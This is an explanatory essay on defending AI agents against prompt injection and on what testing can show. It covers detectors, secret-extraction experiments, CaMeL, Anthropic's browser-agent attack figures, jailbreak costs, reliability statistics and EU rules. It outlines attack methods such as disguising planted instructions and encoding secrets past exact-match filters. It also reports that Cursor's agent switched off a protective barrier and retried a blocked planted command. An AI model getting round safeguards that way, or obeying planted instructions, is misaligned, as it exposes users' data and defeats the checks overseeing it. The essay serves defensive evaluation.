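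A detector can also fail by warning too late, as happened with the agent Manus. According to TechRadar, Manus detected the first hidden instructions that Salt Labs sent, and the researchers succeeded only after trying several ways to disguise them.

### Checks in ordinary code

An attacker's wording can't change how ordinary code applies a fixed rule. A program that blocks every payment above €50 will block a payment of €51, however convincing the planted email is. Many security engineers therefore want such checks to be final, and an April 2026 experiment seems at first to strongly support this view.

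In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a model three secret codes in its instructions and had a second model try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round, kept the five best, and rewrote them for the next round. Five defences that relied wholly or partly on a model's judgement failed. A check on incoming messages lasted 39 rounds, written rules against revealing secrets lasted 49, and the most durable of the five, which put the rules both before and after the other instructions, lasted 277. An output filter, which blocked any answer containing text from the instructions, had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks, half against the filter alone and half against all the defences combined.

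Short tests can make a defence look stronger than it is. In these attacks, the attacker typically got nothing or a harmless fragment for many rounds, then extracted the secrets all at once. None of the five defences had failed completely after 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, so a developer who stopped testing there could have wrongly concluded that a defence would last when it would fail in the 39th round.

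The output filter's perfect score is much weaker evidence, because the filter and the scoring program both checked only for exact copies of the secrets. An answer that encoded a secret or spelled it out character by character would have passed the filter and been counted as no leak, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The 15,000 attacks therefore show only that the filter blocks exact copies, which the code already guaranteed, and secrets may have leaked in other forms.

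In a less prominent result, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something when the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, but even the worst leak scored too low to include any of the three secrets. So the combination did better than any of its parts, at least against this attacker and under the same exact-match scoring. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the report recommends the company's product. The report's simplest advice, not to give the model secrets, is probably its most useful.

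Code can also contain mistakes. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes Forever Security's tests of the browsers inside five AI coding assistants. Two of the assistants, Claude Desktop and VS Code, stopped a local page from reading files outside its project folder. But the check did not apply to background scripts started by the page, so a malicious project could read the whole disk after one click. Codex had no such check. In Cursor, a protective barrier blocked a planted command, but the agent then switched the barrier off and tried the command again, although nothing on the page had told it to.

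Cursor fixed its flaw three weeks after the report, while Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever Security's reports because the user must first agree to trust the project, although Anthropic accepted another company's report filed a day later. Flaws like these are ordinary software bugs, so a programmer can find the missing check, add it and test it. Nobody can yet do that for a model's tendency to treat what it reads as true. But the Cursor case shows that the check has to be out of the agent's reach.

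### Separating the plan from the data

More ambitious designs accept that the model may be deceived and limit what a deceived model can do. The best-known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. An ordinary agent reads the user's instructions I and the untrusted data U together, and either can affect what it does next. CaMeL divides the work between two models:

ordinary agent: steps = M(I, U)

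CaMeL: steps = M₁(I), values = M₂(U)

Suppose a user asks the agent to email the total of the latest invoice to her accountant. The first model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the latest invoice, extracts the total, looks up the accountant in the address book and sends the email. The second model reads the invoice and returns the total, but it can't use any tools. If the invoice contains a planted instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger, the second model may well treat it as genuine, but it can't add a forwarding step to the program.

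A separate piece of ordinary code runs the program and records where each value came from. Before every action, it checks these records against a set of rules. A rule might allow an email only if the recipient's address comes from the user or her address book. If the address came from the invoice, the code blocks the email or prompts the user to decide.

The attacker can still influence the values. A false total on the invoice reaches the accountant just as a true one would, so the design protects much better against planted instructions than against planted facts. The rules help against planted facts only when a value's source shows that it shouldn't be relied on.

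The design also makes the agent less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office and banking work, compared with 84% for an agent without it. The reduction can be much larger. Choi and colleagues tested strict tracking of where data came from, and it more than halved the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Some requests don't fit the design at all. If a user tells an agent to do whatever the landlord asks for in his email, the first model can't plan the steps without the email's contents.

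Someone also has to write the rules, and if users often have to give permission under them, they may get into the habit of approving everything. Gal Weizman of Forever Security says programmers already do this when they are prompted to confirm that they trust a project.

### From 31.5% to zero in the browser

The best results for a commercial product come from Anthropic's tests of browser agents. Professional testers wrote attacks for 129 simulated web environments, and each attack had ten attempts. Anthropic measured its models with and without additional safeguards, including probes, which are small detectors that check the main model's internal representations for signs of an injected instruction. For Opus 5, Anthropic used a stronger set of safeguards called auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

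| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Environments with a success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% | 46.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Opus 4.8, auto mode | 31.5% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Mythos 5, auto mode | 29.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 5, auto mode | 3.7% | 0% | 0% |

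Both the models and the safeguards improved. Without safeguards, Opus 5 was about eight times harder to attack than Opus 4.8. With auto mode, no attempts succeeded even against Mythos 5, although nearly a third succeeded without safeguards. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar improvement in an earlier browser test. The old safeguards lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the new ones lowered it to 1.4%.

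But the zero comes from attacks that the testers developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic warns in its report on Opus 4.8 that such attacks may miss weaknesses specific to other models. The figures for Opus 4.8 without safeguards are identical in both reports, so the attacks on Opus 5 were almost certainly the same. The test of auto mode and Opus 5 was therefore close to the kind of fixed test that Nasr and colleagues criticise and that Anthropic itself calls a common pitfall. An attacker who could study auto mode might do better, though nobody knows by how much.

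Anthropic's other tests of the same models had more mixed results. When Shade attacked coding agents, the probes reduced the success rate per attempt against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. But with 200 attempts per scenario, the share of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 57.5% to 37.5%. For Sonnet 4.6 without extended thinking, the safeguards reduced the success rate per attempt from 45.3% to 8.7%, but the attacker eventually succeeded in every scenario with or without them. For Opus 5, the probes reduced the number of coding scenarios with a success from 13 to 4 out of 40. In graphical interfaces, the attacker succeeded in one of 14 scenarios with or without the probes.

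In coding, Opus 4.8 with safeguards was slightly easier to attack than Opus 4.7 with safeguards, and Anthropic accepted this in return for fewer false alarms. VentureBeat points out that the 0.5% figure applies to Anthropic's own browser products, and that the model comes without these safeguards when other developers use it through Anthropic's API, so companies that build their own agents may not get the protection.

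No outside group appears to have repeated the 129-environment test with auto mode on. Other researchers have successfully attacked browser agents in different ways. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) summarises a University of Washington study of seven browsers with agents. Browsers normally stop one website from reading a user's data on another, but an agent working for the user can see both. In four of the seven, an instruction planted on one page could make the agent read data from another site for the attacker. The researchers ran these tests in January and February, before Anthropic released Opus 4.8.

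*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June the security company LayerX bypassed the safeguards of several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a September demonstration that also covered Claude in Chrome. That attack requires a malicious browser extension, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures for instructions on web pages, but it does show that an attacker who finds one route closed may look for another.

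### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved. It compared the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, with no built-in boundary between them. Training can make the model more likely to treat the two differently, but can't guarantee that it will. The NCSC therefore advises developers to limit the damage a model can do if an attack succeeds.

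OpenAI said much the same that month. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this admission with Anthropic's result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios, which it calls a big deal. Anthropic has been more cautious than the headline, and in November 2025 it described prompt injection as "far from a solved problem".

The two sides partly mean different things by solving prompt injection. One standard is a guarantee that no text can ever mislead the agent. A test with 129 environments can't establish that, and the record of earlier defences gives little reason to expect it from training and detectors. The other standard is to make attacks so rare and difficult that ordinary users can live with them, as most email users live with spam even though few would call it solved. Anthropic's figures are real evidence of progress towards that second standard.

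CaMeL complicates the NCSC's argument because it restores, around a model that lacks it, something like the separation between instructions and data that databases have. For a task whose steps are known in advance, it can guarantee that planted text won't add a step. It can't protect a decision that has to depend on untrusted text. Someone who asks an agent to choose a hotel from its reviews wants the reviews to influence the choice, so false reviews can influence it too. Human travel agents have the same problem, and people don't expect a technical solution to it. How well defences hold therefore probably depends on the task, and the hardest cases will be the open-ended tasks for which people most want agents.

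### The price of a jailbreak

Defences that eventually fail can still be worth having if they make attacks take more work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has measured this for jailbreaks in hours of expert work. In December 2025 it compared the safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works for almost any forbidden request in a given field, in the older model. They needed more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, in the newer one. The institute had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

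At €100 an hour, the cost of an attack would have risen from about €17 to at least €700. That will deter somebody who is just curious, and the extra hours give the provider more time to notice the attempts and close the account. But €700 is still very little for a criminal group or a government. These hours were also worked by experts, and an amateur might never succeed.

Because attackers can reuse a jailbreak, the protection also depends on how quickly the developer blocks it. If a jailbreak takes seven hours to find but works for only one afternoon, the attacker has to search for another the next day. A developer can therefore gain as much from detecting and blocking a jailbreak ten times sooner as from making it ten times harder to find.

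## What can testing establish about a system that will be attacked?

If a spam filter makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen emails, its true error rate is probably low but may not be zero, because the sample could have missed the filter's weak spots by chance. A short calculation shows how high the rate could plausibly be.

If the filter fails on a share p of all emails, it gets through n random tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% standard, the highest p still compatible with a clean result is the one at which this probability is 5%:

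(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a filter makes no errors in n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 tests, the bound is about 0.3%. A filter with a higher error rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such sets of 1,000 tests.

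To show with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one input in a million, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure. If the system fails once, the developer needs about 4.7 million tests in total. The system also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. A system that fails on one input in two million meets the target but has only a 22% chance of getting through three million tests without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would have to fail on only about one input in 28 million.

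A bound on the error rate from testing holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. In the experiment with two spheres, 20 million tests without an error put the network's error rate below about one in 7 million, but a search still found errors close to the points it started from.

### What zero in 129 means

In Anthropic's test of browser agents, no attack succeeded in any of 129 environments, which gives an upper bound of 2.3% (3 divided by 129). Dividing by the number of environments is safer than dividing by all 1,290 attempts, ten per environment, which would give 0.23%. Attempts in the same environment resemble one another, so if the first few fail, the rest probably will too.

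Counting cases rather than scenarios can change the bound a lot. In 2025 Anthropic tested an earlier browser agent on 123 cases built from 29 attack scenarios, and 23.6% of the attacks succeeded when the agent had no safeguards. If none had succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would have been 2.4% counting cases and about 10% counting scenarios.

The zero is also weaker evidence about the safeguards than about the whole product. According to Anthropic, attacks on Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded in only 11 of the 129 environments when the safeguards were off. The model resisted the attacks in the other 118 on its own, so the safeguards were needed in only 11. Zero failures in 11 environments is compatible with the safeguards missing up to 24% of such attacks. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the approximation 3/n is too rough for so few tests.) Attacks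 on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 71 environments without safeguards and in none with them, which gives a bound of 4.1%. The Mythos 5 results are therefore better evidence that the safeguards work, even though both models scored zero.

All these bounds assume that the environments are a random sample of the attacks users will face. But Anthropic selected the environments, and nobody could draw a random sample of future attacks, because many of them don't exist yet.

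Let w be the share of future attacks that are of a kind the testers did not try, and q the rate at which those succeed. The overall success rate is then

(1 − w) · p + w · q

The test puts the success rate of familiar kinds of attack below 2.3% but gives no bound on the rate for new kinds. If 10% of attacks are of a new kind and all of those succeed, the overall rate is about 12%. Attackers determine the share of attacks that are new, and they will push it towards 100% once they notice that the familiar kinds have stopped working. The gap between the two success rates can be large. GPT-5.2, for example, almost never followed planted orders but was misled by planted facts about half the time. Anthropic tells users on its help page for Claude in Chrome that the risk is not zero and that new attacks may emerge that its evaluations did not cover.

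### Failure targets in safety engineering

Industries that build aircraft, cars and power plants had to decide long ago how reliable their systems must be. Many of their standards define levels, with stricter requirements for functions whose failure would do more harm. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compared machine-learning systems with these levels. The general standard, IEC 61508, calls them safety integrity levels. For functions used only occasionally, they correspond roughly to the failure rates below. The last column adds the number of failure-free tests that the rule of three requires.

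| Safety integrity level | Tolerable failures per use | Clean random tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Targets for functions that run continuously are set per hour, and in aviation they range from about one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk systems to one in a billion for the most critical. The rule of three also applies to hours, so showing the strictest rate by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Certifiers therefore also examine the design, the code and how the engineers worked. According to aviation's software standard, nobody can quantify the likelihood of software errors as they can for random hardware faults. Lohn accepts this and uses the rates only to show the order of magnitude.

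The best image classifiers of 2020 named the object in a photograph correctly nearly 90% of the time. Even with five guesses, they failed more than once in 100 uses, which is good enough only for the lowest level in the table. Lohn calculates that a system continuously processing ten images a second would need 99.999997% accuracy to meet even aviation's loosest hourly target. To demonstrate that accuracy by the rule of three, a developer would have to run the system on about 108 million images without an error, which would take 125 days at that speed. Classifiers have improved since 2020, but the number of tests needed to show a given error rate has not changed.

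People don't meet these targets either. On recordings of read newspaper text, human listeners got 5.0% of the words wrong, and the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2 got 3.1% wrong. Lohn points out that engineers have spent a century designing critical systems around fallible operators. The levels apply to a whole function, so a designer can build a reliable function from less reliable parts. In the car industry, two components at level B can together reach level D, the highest, if they fail independently. If an attacker finds one input that defeats both components, their failures are no longer independent.

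The car industry's method also assumes that rare situations will stay rare, and an attacker can break that assumption. Engineers assign a level by rating how severe the injuries from a failure could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver could prevent the accident. A failure that could kill and that the driver can't control gets level A, the lowest, if the situation is very rare, and level D if it is common. Level A corresponds to roughly one failure in a million hours, and level D to one in 100 million. If an attacker can create the rare situation at will, a function rated A needs the reliability of level D, a hundred times what its engineers designed for. They could not have learned this from past road statistics.

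Lohn largely sets attackers aside. He altered 1,000 photographs with blur, noise, darkness and small blocked patches resembling falling snow, and found that the accuracy of five networks declined gradually as the alterations increased, much as human accuracy does. This is reassuring about weather but not about attackers, because snow, as he notes, does not change how it falls in order to interfere with an algorithm. He treats vulnerability to attack as partly a separate matter from certification. Anyone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid from one, but people rely on the law to deter this rather than concluding that cars are badly designed.

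### Attacks as a shortcut

A 2023 study compared the performance of image classifiers under attack with the same kind of target and found an even wider gap. It tested eight kinds of attack, including changes to a few pixels and patches that work on any picture, on networks for handwritten digits and small photographs. No defence improved the results against every attack, and every configuration missed the targets for safety-critical systems by several orders of magnitude. The study also holds that each component has to meet the target on its own, which contradicts Lohn. His reading seems better, since the car industry's standard allows designers to combine weaker components.

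The same researchers proposed using attacks to reduce the amount of testing needed. By their count, the standards require between ten million and a trillion test images, which no developer can run after every change to the software. Dust, lens flare or a failing sensor may occasionally alter an image in the way an attack would, but can't do more harm than the worst possible change. The researchers therefore attack a small sample, 100 images in their experiments, treat the failure rate under attack as an upper bound on the rate in ordinary use, and reject any model whose bound is above the target.

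Testing a system by attacking it works much better for rejecting the system than for approving it. The measured failure rate is an upper bound only if the search finds the worst change, and the researchers acknowledge that their search may not. They also limited most attacks to ten steps. Even if no attack on 100 images succeeded, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, far above one in a million.

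Even a rejection means less when nobody will attack the system. For example, the proposed test would reject the earlier linear cat classifier, although small random changes almost never fooled it. The bound may be correct as an estimate of ordinary reliability, but so high that almost no classifier would pass.

The unit of measurement is also a problem. The study divides the number of errors by the computer's running time so that it can compare the result with targets set per hour. A defence that halves the network's speed therefore halves the measured failure rate, even if it prevents no errors. The researchers report that the defences' small gains came largely from extra running time. For a car, the number that matters is how many errors it makes on the images it has to act on.

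A quick search for errors is still useful as a screening test. If a developer expects attackers and a few seconds of searching produce an error, the developer doesn't need to run three million random tests first.

### Four claims about an email assistant

If clean tests can't establish a failure rate against attackers, a developer has to claim something else. In an example from Anthropic, an assistant reads a user's recent emails and drafts replies to meeting requests. One email looks like a supplier's enquiry but contains hidden instructions to forward every message with the word "confidential" to an outside address. The company selling the assistant could make four kinds of claim about such attacks, illustrated below with invented figures.

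One possible result is a proof within a stated limit, such as that no incoming email can make an email assistant send a message to anyone outside the user's address book. The proof would require a check in ordinary code between the model and the mail server, and an argument that everything the assistant sends has to pass through that check. Because the argument doesn't depend on what the model does, it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A reviewer could refute it by finding one way around the check. For example, the assistant might be able to add a name to the address book or create a forwarding rule, or the mail program might load images from outside addresses, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. Even a sound proof would leave some attacks possible. An attacker who has taken over a colleague's account is already in the address book, and a reply that gives the right person false information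 passes the check.

A claim about how much effort an attack takes needs a threat model. For example, a company might claim that an experienced tester who knows the design of its email assistant, and can send it unlimited emails, needs more than 40 hours to extract a confidential message. To test this, it could hire ten such testers for 40 hours each. If none of them succeeds, the chance that another tester of the same kind would succeed in that time is below 26%, with 95% confidence. Even 400 hours of expert work gives only this loose bound, so estimates of attack effort from a handful of testers are rough. One tester who succeeds within 40 hours would refute the claim, and it would no longer hold once somebody published a working method.

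Testing can establish a limit on the damage a successful attack could do. For example, a company could claim that a hijacked email assistant can expose at most five messages an hour and can't permanently delete anything. To check this, engineers can replace the model with a program that does whatever an attacker would want, and see whether the assistant's permissions stop it from exposing a sixth message within an hour or permanently deleting one. This test doesn't require a working attack, so its result still holds when attackers find new wording. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, one successful attack was an email claiming that messages had to be deleted for security reasons. If deleted messages stay in a folder that the assistant can't empty, the user can restore them in a few minutes. The five exposed messages could still include the one that matters most, so the company would also have to keep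 the most sensitive folders out of the assistant's reach.

The last claim concerns detection and repair, for example that the company notices at least 90% of hijackings within an hour and blocks the attack for all customers within three more. The company could run drills, planting attacks in test accounts without warning the staff who watch for them. By the rule of three, 30 drills without a miss would support the 90% figure. If the staff miss one, the detection rate that the drills support drops to about 84%, and the company needs more drills or a weaker claim. A run of customers reporting thefts the staff missed would refute the claim. The drills have the same weakness as any fixed test, since real attackers can hide their work in ways the drills' designers did not imagine.

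The last two claims can be combined. If an attack hits N accounts, exposes at most m messages an hour from each, and continues for t hours until the repair, the number of exposed messages is at most

N · m · t

If 2,000 accounts can each send five messages an hour and a repair takes four hours, they can send at most 40,000 messages before the repair is finished. The company can calculate this limit without knowing how often the model obeys planted instructions, and can halve it by halving either the hourly limit or the repair time. If nobody notices an attack, it can continue indefinitely, and only the hourly limit still applies.

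The proof and the damage limit depend on code and permissions, which engineers can inspect, while the cost and the detection rate depend on how closely real attackers resemble the testers. A company that can afford only some of this work should probably start with the damage limit, because it is the cheapest to check and still holds if the company misjudges the attacker's skill.

### What the rules require

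Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers these matters for high-risk AI systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They start on 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices.

Under Article 15, providers will have to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The article sets no number for any of the three, and leaves the methods of measurement to benchmarks that the European Commission is to encourage. According to the summary on the Commission's *Article 15* page, providers need measures against attacks that include adversarial examples, poisoned data and breaches of confidentiality. They must also declare the system's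 accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. A buyer will therefore learn how well a system does on average, but the declaration need not include an attack success rate.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes unintended outputs that an adversary causes from those with other causes, such as a shift in the kind of data a system receives. The distinction affects what evidence a provider should present. Random tests on data from the place of use can support a claim about ordinary errors and faults. For attacks, the article calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve them. The four kinds of claim fit that wording better than an error rate does.

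Protection outside the model should count too. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report by European Commission researchers on the original proposal for the law, interprets the cybersecurity requirement as applying to the whole AI system, not just the model. On that interpretation, the address-book check would help the email assistant comply even if its model remained easy to fool.

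The American counterpart, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 taxonomy (AI 100-2), is a reference work, not a law. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities and by the stage at which they occur, and it discusses the limits of known defences. Companies can use it to write a threat model that others will understand, but it does not set a threshold for passing either.

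A single legal limit on attack success rates would be hard to defend, although leaving one out invites criticism. The success rate depends on the attacker's skill, the number of attempts and the setting, so a law that required a rate below 1% would also have to specify all three. Developers would then prepare for the specified attacks.

### Who needs robustness?

Making a model more robust usually costs money and some accuracy on ordinary inputs, and not every company gets enough in return. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare the two costs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, z the accuracy that a robust version gives up, and k the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds,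 and their equation lets the robust model fail on attacks as often as on anything else. Measured in ordinary errors, the two models cost the same when

(1 − p)(1 − A) + kp = (1 − A + z)(1 − p + kp)

Solving for z gives the most accuracy that is worth giving up:

z = Akp / (1 − p + kp)

Raff and colleagues consider a model with 95% accuracy that receives one attack in every 100 inputs. If an attack does no more harm than an ordinary error, the robust version has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. This minimum changes greatly with the attack rate and the relative harm of an attack. The table shows z in percentage points for the same 95% model.

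| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as an error | 100 times as much | 10,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 48 | 94 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.095 | 8.6 | 86 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.095 | 8.6 |

The calculation leaves out the computation needed for training. Raff and colleagues estimate that a robust model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual computation to train, and they conclude that most companies should not build one. This seems clearly right for a shop that sorts product photographs, where attacks are rare and cost little.

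It is less clear for agents, because an attacker can choose the action and k may be very large. Adding CaMeL to an agent reduced the share of tasks it completed from 84% to 77%. On the same assumptions, that loss is worthwhile if one task in 1,000 contains an attack and a successful attack does at least 91 times as much harm as an uncompleted task. If only one task in 100,000 contains an attack, the harm must be about 9,100 times as great. An attack on an agent that only looks up train times will never do that much harm, but an attack on one that can empty a bank account easily could.

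The model's weakness is that it treats p as fixed. Attackers come back when something works, so p depends on how vulnerable the system is. Raff and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of the system's decisions, which gives an upper limit on p. If the reviewers check 3,000 decisions and find no attack, p was below 0.1%, provided that they would have recognised one. This limit applies only to the period sampled, so a company that relies on it has to keep checking.

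There is often a simpler remedy than a robust model. Raff and colleagues describe fraudsters who used stolen photographs and faked video to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office, then obtained $77 million through false invoices. A face recogniser that was harder to fool might have helped, but Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and sign invoices with a cryptographic key. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis can edit the medical record more easily than alter a scan to deceive a classifier, so the hospital should protect the record first.

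Other companies don't have that option. The antivirus maker Cylance sold its detector to the public, so anyone could take it apart. Researchers found which text the product associated with harmless programs, and got malicious files past it by adding that text. Raff and colleagues regard a more robust model as one of the few workable remedies in that case. They also recommend robustness for governments, banks, and companies whose models many others build into their own products. They expect more organizations to need it, because attacking the model will eventually become the easiest route left as companies close the easier ones.

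Accepting the risk is reasonable when an attacker would gain little, the damage would be small and reversible, and someone would soon notice it. The people who would bear the loss should be the ones who accept the risk. If most of the harm falls on a company's customers and the company counts only its own losses, it will set k too low, and the result of the formula will be to do nothing. A user can make the same decision task by task. Anthropic advises people not to use Claude in Chrome on sensitive sites, and to consider giving it a separate browser profile that isn't logged in to their important accounts.
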